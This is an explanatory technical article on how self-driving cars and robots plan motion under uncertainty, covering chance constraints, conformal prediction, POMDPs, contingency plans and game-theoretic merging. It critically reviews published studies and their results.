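Widening the forecast to be safe can make the plan more dangerous. A larger σ always increases the clearance in the formula above, but some planners instead calculate the probability that another road user will be at a particular spot, and that probability can fall as σ grows. Engineers call this probability dilution. Suppose the ego car would hit another car that was within 2 metres of a point, and the forecast is centred on that point. The collision probability is 95% with a standard deviation of 1 metre and 16% with 10 metres. With 50 metres it is 3%, so a planner with a 5% limit would drive straight through the other car's most likely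 position.

In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a small robot in a crowded corridor. When they exaggerated the uncertainty about pedestrians but understated the uncertainty about the robot's own position, the robot reached its goal in 95% of runs, in 57 seconds on average. When they exaggerated both, it sped up and took 47 seconds, but it succeeded in only 67% of runs. At ordinary settings, the robot succeeded in 78% of runs when the planner accounted for both kinds of uncertainty, compared with 50% when it ignored uncertainty about the robot's own position.

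### Counting how bad a collision would be

A chance constraint treats a scrape and a serious crash alike. Conditional value at risk takes severity into account by averaging the loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. Take two plans, each with ten equally likely outcomes, and use the impact speed as the loss:

| Plan | Outcomes | Probability of collision | Average loss in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
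| A | Nine without a collision, one at 15 m/s | 10% | 7.5 m/s |
| B | Eight without a collision, two at 1 m/s | 20% | 1 m/s |

A chance constraint of 10% accepts plan A and rejects plan B. A limit of 2 metres per second on the conditional value at risk rejects plan A and accepts plan B, which most passengers would surely prefer. The probabilities are far too high for a real car, but they keep the example small. The adjustable caution level in the planner by Ge and colleagues works on the same principle.

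This measure requires someone to assign a loss to every outcome, and it depends just as heavily on how well the model describes rare events.

Engineers also use conditional value at risk as a substitute for a chance constraint, because the software that searches for the best plan has difficulty with a yes-or-no count of collisions. The substitute is more cautious. Suppose at most two of ten equally likely outcomes may fall short of a safe distance. In the worst outcome the ego car is 1 metre too close, and in the second worst it has 0.2 metres to spare. Only one outcome falls short, so the plan meets the chance constraint. But the average over the worst two is 0.4 metres too close, so the substitute rejects the plan. Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, point out that this extra caution is a problem where there is little room.

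### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin without assuming a bell curve. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Collect N past forecasts that played no part in training the forecaster. For each one, record the largest distance, at any moment, between the predicted and actual positions.
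2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. Take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted failure rate.
3. Enlarge every new forecast by that distance and keep the ego car outside the result.

With 99 past forecasts and a failure rate of 10%, the planner uses the 90th smallest error. If that is 1.8 metres, the ego car must stay an extra 1.8 metres away from the other car's predicted position throughout the plan.

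The procedure guarantees at least a 90% probability that a new driver will stay inside the enlarged forecast for the whole plan. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. The guarantee holds even for a poor forecaster, but the margin is larger. Each error is measured over the whole plan, so the planner doesn't have to divide the risk among time steps.

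The 90% guarantee is an average over all drivers, so it still holds if four-fifths of drivers are calm and stay inside the forecast 98% of the time while the other fifth stay inside only 58% of the time. Conformal prediction also doesn't solve the problem of rare events, because guaranteeing a failure rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 past errors, and guaranteeing one in ten million requires almost ten million. With fewer, the procedure gives an infinite margin.

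### When the past errors no longer apply

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case could swap places with any of the old ones without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails when people react to the car. For example, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may stay on the kerb if the car accelerates. A new margin changes how the car drives, which changes how people respond, so the errors used to calculate the margin no longer apply.

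Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moved away from an approaching car, and used a forecaster that ignored this reaction. A single calibration gave a margin of about 0.54 metres around the forecast. The pedestrian's path should have stayed within this margin 90% of the time but almost never did. The guarantee had failed, although this was not necessarily dangerous, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

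They start with a large margin, run the plan many times and recalculate the margin from the new errors. Before changing the plan, the software adds an allowance for how much the change could affect people's behaviour. In the simulation, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres and kept the promised 90% coverage. The method needs a known limit on how strongly people react to the car, and the proof that the margin settles applies only if the reaction is weak enough. Each round also used 1,000 runs, which would be hard to arrange with real pedestrians. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly and give conditions under which the process settles.

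The correction matters less if others hardly change their behaviour. In a second test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues used simulated drones trained together to avoid one another, and even the uncorrected methods had no collisions.

Changes such as bad weather or a move to a new city can also break exchangeability, even if the ego car has no effect on anyone. *When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses planning when the behaviour the car meets later differs in this way from the calibration data. Engineers can enlarge the margin to allow for a certain amount of change, but the guarantee then holds only if the real change is no greater.

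### Tighter constraints and a lorry changing lanes

Recent work tries to save time by making the constraints more exact. Modelling a long vehicle as a circle wastes space, since a circle around an 18-metre lorry would be wider than four lanes. *U-OBCA* (2026) instead applies the chance constraint to the distance between the shapes of the vehicle and the obstacle, and makes the constraint robust to errors in the estimated probabilities.

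Börve and colleagues (October 2025) also used accurate outlines, for a lorry with a trailer. They assumed that another driver would either brake or keep a steady speed, with probabilities that depended on the positions of both vehicles. The planner arranged the possible sequences of decisions in a tree and limited the probability of coming within 0.6 metres of the other vehicle to 5%. They tried applying this limit to the whole plan, to each time step and to each point where the driver makes a decision.

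The study compared its constraint with two alternatives. One was a robust planner, which guarded against every decision the human drivers might make, however unlikely. The other planner used an earlier approximation that replaces the yes-or-no test for a violation with a smooth curve, which assigns some risk even to plans that keep the required distance. With the study's settings, if a future was certain to happen, a plan would need a clearance of about 1.26 metres, instead of 0.6, to count as less than a 5% risk.

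In the first test, two lorries approached an unregulated crossing, each 15 metres away and travelling at 20 km/h. Each planner made one plan and did not revise it, and the researchers simulated the other driver's decisions 10,000 times. The robust planner never crossed first. With the new constraint applied at each time step, the ego lorry crossed first without a violation in 50.0% of runs and came too close in 4.9%. With the limit on the whole plan, it crossed first without a violation in 47.6% of runs and came too close in 1.7%.

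Applying the limit to the whole plan again led to double counting. The planner used its full allowance of 0.05 violations per run, but these occurred in only 1.7% of runs, with about three violated time steps in each. The version that applied the limit at each decision never crossed first, because it did not account for how unlikely the driver was to reach some of those decisions.

In the second test, the lorry had to move into the next lane within 15 seconds, in dense traffic at about 20 km/h, as if to reach a motorway exit. It needed the driver of another lorry to slow down and make room. This time the planner kept replanning, and it had learned the probabilities of the driver's decisions from 100 earlier simulations. Each planner had 100 runs:

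| Planner | Lane changes completed | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 69% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Smooth approximation (three versions) | 71–76% | 0 | 1.08–1.43 |
| New constraint (three versions) | 77–81% | 0 | 0.63–0.65 |

The cost combines deviations from the desired lane and speed with the effort and abruptness of the controls. Its drop of about a third is the clearest benefit. The gain in completed lane changes is less certain, because a difference of about ten percentage points in 100 runs could be due to chance. For two of the seven planners, the published completion and timeout rates also add up to more than 100%.

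The safety result is weak too, since a planner that crashed in 1% of lane changes would still have about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash. By Cheng and colleagues' reasoning, a planner that used up a 5% limit in every 4.5-second plan would commit a violation every minute and a half on average. The simulated driver also had only two options. Börve and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilistic guarantee no longer holds once the planner learns the driver's probabilities from data, as it would have to on a real road.

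## Plans that expect to learn what the driver will do

Planners that limit the risk of collision usually choose a single path without accounting for how the forecast will improve, even though a second later the car will have more evidence about what an oncoming driver intends. A planner that allows for this can leave the decision open by choosing an action now that suits more than one outcome. This saves time if the evidence arrives before the car has to commit to a path.

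### The value of deciding later

Suppose the ego car is approaching a left turn, and its belief is 60% that the oncoming driver will give way and 40% that the driver will continue. The planner can commit to turning, commit to stopping, or roll forward slowly for one second and then choose. Stopping costs 6 seconds and rolling forward costs 1. Turning in front of a driver who continues would force both cars to brake hard, which the planner treats as equivalent to 50 seconds of delay. (All these numbers are invented.)

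Turning at once has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 50 = 20 seconds, so a planner that has to commit now will stop, with a penalty of 6 seconds. If one second of watching would reveal the driver's intention with certainty, rolling forward would have an expected penalty of 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 seconds.

Real observations are less conclusive. Suppose the evidence points to the true intention 90% of the time. If the driver then shows signs of giving way, the probability that they are giving way is 93%, and turning is the better choice. If the driver shows signs of continuing, the ego car stops. Rolling forward then loses 5.5 seconds on average, which is barely better than stopping at once.

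Waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence could change the decision. If the evidence is right only 80% of the time, the ego car should stop whatever it sees, because even after signs of giving way there is a 14% chance that the driver will continue. In that case, rolling forward wastes 7 seconds.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Sunberg and Kochenderfer define it by seven parts:

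- S is the set of possible states. A state includes every car's position and speed, and also hidden facts such as a driver's intention or style.
- A is the set of actions open to the ego car.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step, which can be negative.
- O is the set of possible observations.
- Z(o | s, a, s′) is the probability of observation o after that step.
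- γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

If the car could observe the whole state, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process. Since it can't, the planner has to choose actions using its belief b. It looks for a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every belief, with the highest value of

V(b) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(bₜ), sₜ₊₁) | b₀ = b ]

The sum includes the beliefs bₜ that the car will hold after later observations, so a policy that maximises V automatically takes future learning into account.

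No known method solves such problems exactly and fast enough for traffic, so planners approximate the answer by tree search. The software draws a guess about the hidden facts from its belief, simulates an action, generates an observation that might follow and continues from there. It repeats this many times, running more simulations of the actions that look promising. The car carries out the best first action found, then searches again with an updated belief.

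Some planners save computing time by assuming something simpler about what they will learn. In the left-turn example, with evidence that is right 90% of the time, these assumptions lead to different choices:

| Assumption | Choice | Cost the planner expects | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver will do the most likely thing | Turn | 0 s | 20 s |
| Observations will reveal nothing | Stop | 6 s | 6 s |
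| The next observation will reveal everything | Roll forward | 3.4 s | 5.5 s |
| The next observation will be right 90% of the time | Roll forward | 5.5 s | 5.5 s |

QMDP is a method that plans as if the next observation will reveal everything. It makes the right choice in this example, but from a slightly wrong assumption. If the evidence were right only 80% of the time, QMDP would still roll forward and lose a second, while a planner that assumed 80% accuracy would stop at once. QMDP also never takes an otherwise worse action to gain information, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway.

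### Three lane changes in 1,000 metres

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway lane-change test compares these assumptions directly. Every planner used the same kind of tree search, so the differences in results came from how each treated the other drivers' styles. The planners chose an action every 0.75 seconds, after simulating 1,000 futures of up to 30 seconds. They had the exact position and speed of every nearby car.

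| Planner | How it treats a driver's style |
|---|---|
| Average driver | Gives every driver the same normal settings |
| No learning | Treats the style as newly random at every step |
| Best estimate | Watches the driver, then plans as if its average guess were exactly right |
| QMDP | Uses its whole range of guesses, but assumes that the next step will reveal the style |
| Full belief | Uses its whole range of guesses and narrows it along each simulated future |

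The full-belief planner typically halved the rate of unsafe events or raised the success rate by half compared with the average-driver and no-learning planners. The best-estimate planner usually did better than those two, but it was overconfident and had more unsafe events than its success rate justified. QMDP improved on it by considering the whole range of guesses. The full-belief planner clearly beat QMDP only when a driver's habits were unrelated to one another, and even then it did much worse than a planner that had every driver's true settings.

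Sunberg and Kochenderfer say QMDP did nearly as well as the full-belief planner because the ego car learned about the other drivers just by driving along. It therefore didn't matter much that QMDP never takes an action in order to gather information. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) had measured efficiency by the average time to reach the far lane. They too found that planners that inferred driving styles came close to the ideal when drivers' hidden habits were correlated with visible ones.

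The test can't measure how any of these planners affects crashes. The simulated drivers never crash, and the software removed any ego action that would lead to a collision. It also always left the ego car able to brake hard enough to stop if the car ahead braked at 8 metres per second squared. Sunberg and Kochenderfer justify this by saying a real car would probably have a separate layer to prevent crashes, such as a safety filter. The halved rate therefore refers to runs in which some vehicle braked hard or drove very slowly.

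A heavier safety penalty sometimes led to more unsafe runs, probably because the more cautious car spent longer on the road. For example, a bold plan might cause 0.5 hard-braking events per kilometre and finish the lane changes in 400 metres, while a cautious plan causes 0.4 per kilometre but needs 700 metres. The cautious plan would then cause 0.28 events per attempt, compared with 0.20 for the bold one. It may also have mattered that the penalty applied to every unsafe event, while the results counted only whether a run had at least one, and that the planner's search was partly random.

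Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested the planners on drivers who varied more than the planners assumed. Performance fell considerably when the range of driver behavior was doubled, so that preferred time gaps, for example, ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds instead of from 1 to 2. When drivers varied less than assumed, performance hardly suffered. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a range that is too wide. This does little harm to a planner that learns, because observations soon narrow the range for each driver.

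The paper names the driver model as the study's main weakness. The simulated drivers had fixed habits and intentions, so none changed their mind and let the ego car in.

### Newer planners of this kind

A planner that reasons about intentions depends heavily on its other assumptions. For example, its guess about how fast another driver wants to go can affect whether it goes ahead of that driver or behind. Tas (2023), in *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Partially Observable Environments*, simulated a roundabout where another car might leave or continue around. The other car followed the same recorded path every time. The ego car gave way when the assumed desired speeds were 4 metres per second for itself and 10 for the other car, but entered first when they were 6.55 and 5.

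Computing time also limited the plans. Tas wanted them to reach at least 5 seconds ahead and allowed one second to compute each one. With 20 guesses in each belief, the plans reached 3 seconds ahead on average, and with 10 guesses they reached 4. The best immediate action usually stopped changing after 0.2 seconds of computing, which is reassuring because the car carries out only the start of each plan.

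*Vec-QMDP* (2026) reduces computation by giving the ego car only nine options. The car can follow one of three paths, either directly or shifted one metre to the left or right, and it keeps to its choice for 2 seconds. An 8-second plan is therefore a sequence of four choices, with 6,561 possible sequences. The system gets its belief about the other drivers' intentions from a learned forecaster. It uses the QMDP assumption that these intentions will be known after one step, which lets it work out each possible future separately, on many processor units at once.

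Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025), in *HyPlan*, combine tree search with a neural network that estimates how good a belief is for the ego car. When the network is confident in its estimate, the search stops early. They tested the system in simulated scenes where pedestrians crossed the road, based on the most critical situations in a German accident study:

| Planner | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time |
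|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone (NavPPO) | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| Tree search alone (IS-DESPOTp) | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| Search with learned attention (LEADER) | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan had the fewest crashes and near misses but took 57% longer to reach the goal than the neural network alone. Planning with a belief therefore doesn't guarantee efficient driving. The result depends on how heavily the reward penalises danger and on how good the search is. When Pfaffmann and colleagues removed the step that corrects the network's confidence, the search ended too early, and this version was the fastest to compute but the least safe.

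*DriveMind* (2026) tests belief tracking more directly by comparing one driving system with and without it on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation benchmark. Belief tracking raised the share of successful runs from 41% to 54% overall, from 30% to 70% in give-way scenes, and from 58% to 91% in overtaking. Both of these scene types depend on other road users. In one example, the system first gave equal weight to several explanations of a cyclist's behaviour, then shifted towards slowing down as the cyclist began to cross. The system was not the best at every type of task, and it still failed almost half of all runs.

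### A shared start and separate continuations

A POMDP search tree can branch after every action and observation, so it grows very quickly. A contingency plan is much smaller. Its shared first part is called the trunk, and the time at which its branches separate is the branching time, t_b. Bajcsy and colleagues give the usual formula, in which the planner minimises

J_shared(x₀ … x_tb) + Σ_g b(g) × J_branch(x_tb+1 … x_N, g)

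Here x₀ to x_N are the ego car's planned positions and g is an intention of the other driver. J_shared is the cost of the trunk, which includes a penalty for conflicts with any of the predicted intentions. J_branch is the cost of a continuation, which has to avoid only what the driver does under g. The belief b(g) weights each branch, so likelier intentions influence the trunk more.

Suppose an ego car will be 5 metres from the oncoming lane at the branching time. Its best speed there is 8 metres per second if the other driver gives way and 2 if the driver continues. If the planner minimises the expected squared difference from the best speed, the ideal trunk speed is the average of these two speeds, weighted by the probability of each outcome. This is 5.6 metres per second when the chance of giving way is 60%, and 7.4 when it is 90%.

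The planner can also require every branch to be safe, however unlikely it is. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within 5 metres only if it is travelling at 6.3 metres per second or less. With this limit, the trunk speed is 5.6 metres per second at a 60% chance and 6.3 at 90%. At either probability, a planner that guarded against both intentions for the whole plan would have to stop before the lane, whereas the contingency plan lets the car arrive at a useful speed and still be able to stop.

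Zheng and colleagues point out that if the branches separate immediately, there is no trunk, and the planner acts as if it already knew the driver's intention. If the branches never separate within the plan, they note, the ego car must find a single path that works for every intention. The car carries out only the first step of the trunk before replanning, so it may never follow any of the branches as planned. The branches still constrain the trunk, which must keep each of them possible.

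Simulations and one test on a real car have used this kind of planning. In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026), a car travelling at 48 km/h approaches pedestrians who may or may not cross, and the less likely they are to cross, the less it brakes in advance. With four pedestrians, there are 16 combinations of who intends to cross and who doesn't, but the planner needs only five branches, because a car that stops for the first person to cross doesn't need separate plans for the people beyond.

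Tas tested an automated car on a real road, where it approached a T-junction with right of way. A person drove another car towards the junction fast enough to suggest that it would not give way, then braked at the last moment. The automated car slowed slightly and kept open the option of stopping before the junction. Once the other car could clearly give way with comfortable braking, the planner dropped that option and the automated car continued at its desired speed. The other car sent its position and speed by radio, so the test did not include perception errors. The detailed results also come from a single run, although the team repeated the demonstration for outside experts.

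In the nuPlan comparison by Bouzidi and colleagues, the contingency planner had fewer collisions than the single-forecast planner but drove more slowly. Contingency planning saves time compared with guarding against everything the driver might do, but it can still take longer than a planner that plans only for the most likely outcome.

### How long learning takes

The trunk has to last until the ego car can tell which branch to follow. Bayes' rule gives a simple estimate of this time if the belief is written as odds, the probability of one intention divided by the probability of the other. Each observation multiplies the odds by how much more likely it is under the true intention. If every observation favours the truth by 1.5 to 1, the odds after n observations are

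new odds = old odds × 1.5ⁿ

A 90% belief in the true intention means odds of 9 to 1. Starting from an even belief, five observations bring the odds to 7.6 to 1 and six bring them to 11.4 to 1, so the ego car needs six. If the belief starts at 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must grow by a factor of 81, which takes 11 observations.

At ten observations a second, these times are 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. An oncoming car at 15 metres per second travels 9 metres in the shorter time and 16.5 metres in the longer one. A wrong initial belief nearly doubles the delay, but weak evidence lengthens it more. If each observation favours the truth by only 1.1 to 1, as it might while the other car is still far from the junction, the ego car needs 24 observations if it starts with an even belief and 47 if it starts with a 10% belief in the truth. Successive observations of the same driver also repeat some of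 the same information, so the real times are longer.

### A left turn with different branching times

Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the longest time the software could take to learn a driver's intention, and used it as the branching time. They found it by searching for the driving that would keep the software uncertain for longest. They applied the method from their bookshop test to a simulated left turn, where the oncoming driver might go straight or turn left. The software observed that driver about 11 times a second and treated an intention as known once it was 90% confident.

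If drivers could take any action, they could keep their intention unclear by never completing either manoeuvre. To prevent this, the researchers allowed only actions with a probability of at least 27% given the driver's true intention. They found the longest it could take to learn each intention and set the branching time to the greater of the two.

They compared this planner with one that guarded against both intentions throughout, and with one that branched after 0.33 seconds, a time chosen without any such analysis. In 0.33 seconds, the software receives only three new observations. With evidence of 1.5 to 1, these would raise an even belief to just 77%. The simulations varied the starting speeds of both cars, the driver's intention and the initial belief. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

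| Planner | Initial belief | Distance left to the goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | – | 6.88 m (1.14) | 0.73 m (0.95) |
| Branches at 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m (1.89) | 0.19 m (0.21) |
| Branches at 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m (0.79) | −0.76 m (1.19) |
| Branches at 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m (1.89) | −1.55 m (0.99) |
| Branches at worst-case learning time | Correct | 2.33 m (2.29) | 0.58 m (0.77) |
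| Branches at worst-case learning time | Even | 3.42 m (3.13) | 0.55 m (0.77) |
| Branches at worst-case learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m (2.88) | 0.54 m (0.88) |

When the car initially considered both of the other driver's possible intentions equally likely, branching at the worst-case learning time left it about half as far from its goal as guarding against both intentions. Most of this advantage disappeared when its initial belief favored the wrong intention. Branching early gained little. Even when the initial belief was correct, the car that branched at 0.33 seconds made less progress and came closer to the other car than the one that branched later.

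A negative gap means that the cars overlapped, so the averages of −0.76 and −1.55 metres show that some of the early-branching runs ended in a collision. The planners with positive averages may also have had collisions. With an even belief, the planner that branched at the worst-case learning time had an average gap of 0.55 metres and a standard deviation of 0.77. If its gaps followed a bell curve, about 24% of them would be negative.

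The gaps may not follow a bell curve, though. If they were 0.17 metres in four-fifths of runs and 2.09 metres in the rest, the average and standard deviation would be the same, but no run would end in a collision. The table fits either possibility. Bajcsy and colleagues describe these plans as safe, but confirming that every run was safe would require a count of collisions or the smallest gap in any run.

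The same doubt applies to the planner that guarded against both intentions throughout, since its standard deviation was also larger than its average gap. The formula penalizes collisions but doesn't forbid them, so a planner of this kind can accept a predicted overlap if every alternative scores worse.

### Choosing when to branch

The ego car cannot sensibly commit before the learning time has passed, but it must commit while both branches are still possible. If it is 10 metres from the oncoming lane, travelling at 5 metres per second and able to brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 3.1 metres to stop, so it must decide within 1.4 seconds. That is enough time to collect 11 observations at ten a second, but not 24. At 3 metres per second, it would have 3 seconds, which is enough for 24. A slower approach can therefore save time overall by avoiding a full stop.

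Zheng and colleagues describe several ways to set the branching time automatically. Some planners branch once the predicted paths for different intentions are a set distance apart, or once their probability distributions barely overlap. These checks are quick, but someone has to tune the thresholds. Others use reachable sets to find the last moment at which every branch still has a safe continuation. This guarantees safety if the model's assumptions hold, but it can be very cautious. In a newer method, the planner optimises the branching time along with its other variables. Zheng and colleagues suggest using reachable sets to find the safe window and then optimising the branching time within it.

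In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a learned planner scores the early part of a trajectory by its worst predicted outcome and the later part by the average over outcomes. The paper reports how the switching time affected 3-second plans on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives:

| Switch from worst case to average | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s (average throughout) | 0.88 m | 0.17% |
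| 1 s | 0.71 m | 0.07% |
| 2 s | 0.76 m | 0.13% |
| 3 s (worst case throughout) | 0.86 m | 0.19% |

Guarding against the worst case for the whole plan was no safer than never guarding against it, and guarding for one second worked best. But this test compares plans with recordings, so other drivers could not react to the ego car. The collision rates are also so low that the differences between them may come from only a few collisions.

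A single branching time fits poorly when several people are involved, because the ego car may learn one person's intention well before another's. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets a plan branch once for each person. The plan branches first on what the nearer person does, and each of those branches splits again later, when the planner expects to know what the next person will do.

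In 100 pairs of simulated runs, each pair under identical conditions, a robot had to pass two people, the second of whom started moving later. The robot passed both people safely and in time in 94 runs when it planned with several branching times, and in 66 when it planned with only one. In the 62 pairs where both methods succeeded, the plans with several branching times had a 15% lower cost and smoother controls. The method with a single branching time succeeded in four of the six pairs where the other failed.

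In some of these failures, the robot effectively froze. It had not allowed enough for the second encounter, slowed down too much and was left with no way through. In others, the solver did not finish its calculation properly, which led to safety violations. Failures were more likely when the two people were close together and had opposite intentions, because the robot had little time to adapt from one to the other.

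### Computing cost and missing branches

The new method reduced the average computing time per step from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds. Each simulated step lasted 0.2 seconds, so the planner was still too slow to run live at that rate. In an overtaking test with four other vehicles, each with two possible intentions, the planner considered 16 combinations and took 2.14 seconds per step.

The number of branches multiplies with every driver and every decision. If four drivers each have two options and can choose again at three points in the plan, there are 4,096 combinations. Solvers designed for tree-shaped problems can split the work among processors. Zheng and colleagues cite planners for dense traffic that run in tens of milliseconds, but note that this works for trees of limited size. For larger trees, the planner has to discard branches, possibly including the one that matters.

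A contingency plan protects the ego car only against the outcomes it has a branch for. A plan with one branch for an oncoming driver who continues and another for one who gives way offers no protection against a driver who starts to give way and then accelerates. A plan can also be safe on every branch and still end where a crash is unavoidable a second later. Zheng and colleagues recommend requiring every branch to end in a state from which the car can always remain safe, and running a safety filter alongside the planner. Both measures still depend on the limits assumed for other drivers.

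Planners that learn their branches from data have the same gap. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible trajectories, to generate several short shared segments and a set of longer continuations for each. Zheng and colleagues point out that *CoPlanner* branches at a fixed time, weights all the continuations equally, and can't guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step. Equal weighting loses part of the benefit of a belief, because an unlikely continuation then slows the car as much as a likely one.

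Many contingency planners also depend on predictions from separate software, so they can be no better calibrated than those predictions. If the software is overconfident, the planner chooses a branch too early, as in the runs that branched at 0.33 seconds. Many of these planners also assume that the ego car's actions don't change the probabilities of the branches. In a left turn, for example, they don't account for the fact that rolling forward may persuade the oncoming driver to slow down.

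## Planning for how drivers react to the car

A planner that ignores how other drivers will react to the ego car can miss an easy merge on a busy road. Suppose the cars in the next lane travel at 10 metres per second with 15-metre gaps between them, and the ego car needs a gap of 19 metres to merge safely. A planner that predicts a constant speed for every driver will wait until the traffic thins out. But if the driver behind one of the gaps decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, that gap grows by the required 4 metres in 2.8 seconds. Drivers often make room when they see a car start to move over, so the ego car can create the gap it needs by starting to do so.

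### The driver as a follower

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that takes such reactions into account. It treats the encounter as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, in which the ego car moves first and the driver chooses the best response:

h*(r) = arg max_h R_H(x, r, h)

r* = arg max_r R_R(x, r, h*(r))

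Here x is the current state of both cars, r is a sequence of controls for the ego car and h is a sequence for the driver. R_H scores the outcome for the driver, and R_R scores it for the ego car. For each possible plan r, the software works out the driver's best response, h*(r). It then picks the plan with the best R_R score given that response.

The planner needs to know what the driver wants. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, represents this with R_H, a weighted sum of features such as the distances to other cars, lane boundaries and the edges of the road. The team used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the weights from people's driving in a simulator. This method searches for weights that make the recorded driving close to the best available choice.

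The planner influenced other drivers without being programmed to signal to them. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. In a user study, Sadigh and colleagues found that the planner could get people to change their driving as intended. This supports the idea that drivers respond to the car, but doesn't establish how reliably.

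*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner of this kind over repeated encounters. Ten people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. Everyone met the self-driving car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The planner was designed to slow the human drivers down without a collision.

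The self-driving car influenced people at first, but the effect faded. By the last encounter, online participants passed it significantly more often on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout they had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had priority. Simulator participants made significantly more progress by the end in all three settings. They had practised without the self-driving car until they reached expert-level scores, so they had probably learned how to deal with it rather than how to drive better.

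These participants had no reason to help a car whose only goal was to slow them down, and they lost only points if they crashed. Real drivers may keep making room for a car that needs to merge. Still, a planner that assumes a fixed response will be wrong about anyone who has learned to expect its moves. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025) therefore models how each encounter changes a person's later behaviour. In studies with 11 people near a drone and 20 in a driving simulator, its planners maintained their influence better than earlier ones across more than 25 encounters.

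### A robot in a crowded cafeteria

The largest experiment on whether it helps to expect cooperation involved pedestrians rather than drivers. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues completed 488 runs in which a robot crossed 6 metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime. They put a sun hat on the robot because people in the crowd hardly noticed it otherwise.

The cooperative planners started with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. They then multiplied the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

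1 − α × exp(−d ÷ 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they leave each other, and α sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.9 and h at 0.5 metres, the factor is 0.98 when two people are 2 metres apart and 0.1 when they are in the same place. Combinations in which everyone makes room therefore become the most probable, and the robot follows its part of the most probable combination.

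An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither of them was making progress towards avoiding the other. Runs that ended this way counted as unsafe:

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Expects cooperation, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Expects cooperation, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

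The planner that predicted each person separately happened to meet denser crowds than the other two. The last column gives estimates of how the other two would have done in the same crowds, based on the published counts at each density. By this estimate, expecting cooperation roughly halved the rate of unsafe runs, compared with a threefold improvement in the raw figures.

The planner in the second row did better than the one in the first, even though its model of where each person was going was simpler. Modelling cooperation therefore mattered more than predicting individuals better. When the planner didn't model cooperation, many of its failures came from the freezing robot problem, as the robot crept along the walls to avoid people.

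Trautman and colleagues also tested a simple planner that drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped for people. It was always safe but couldn't make progress at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. At most densities, the better cooperative planner took about as long as a person steering the robot by remote control. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed. An operator always stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved.

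The reasons for modelling people's reactions also apply to cars, but the robot's safety figures don't. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, and it could stop in half a second, within about 8 centimetres. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 28 metres to stop. The robot can stop if a pedestrian doesn't make room, but a car may already be too close to stop in time. Drivers also have fewer ways to make room than pedestrians do, since a driver who stays in lane can only change speed.

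### A merging game with numbers

A small example shows how sure the ego car must be that a driver will yield. Suppose it can merge in front of the driver or wait, and the driver can yield or continue. Each cell gives the cost to the ego car, then the cost to the driver, in seconds of delay. As in the earlier left-turn example, hard braking by both cars counts as 50 seconds. (The numbers are invented.)

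| | Driver yields | Driver continues |
|---|---|---|
| Ego car goes | 0, 2 | 50, 50 |
| Ego car waits | 6, 3 | 4, 0 |

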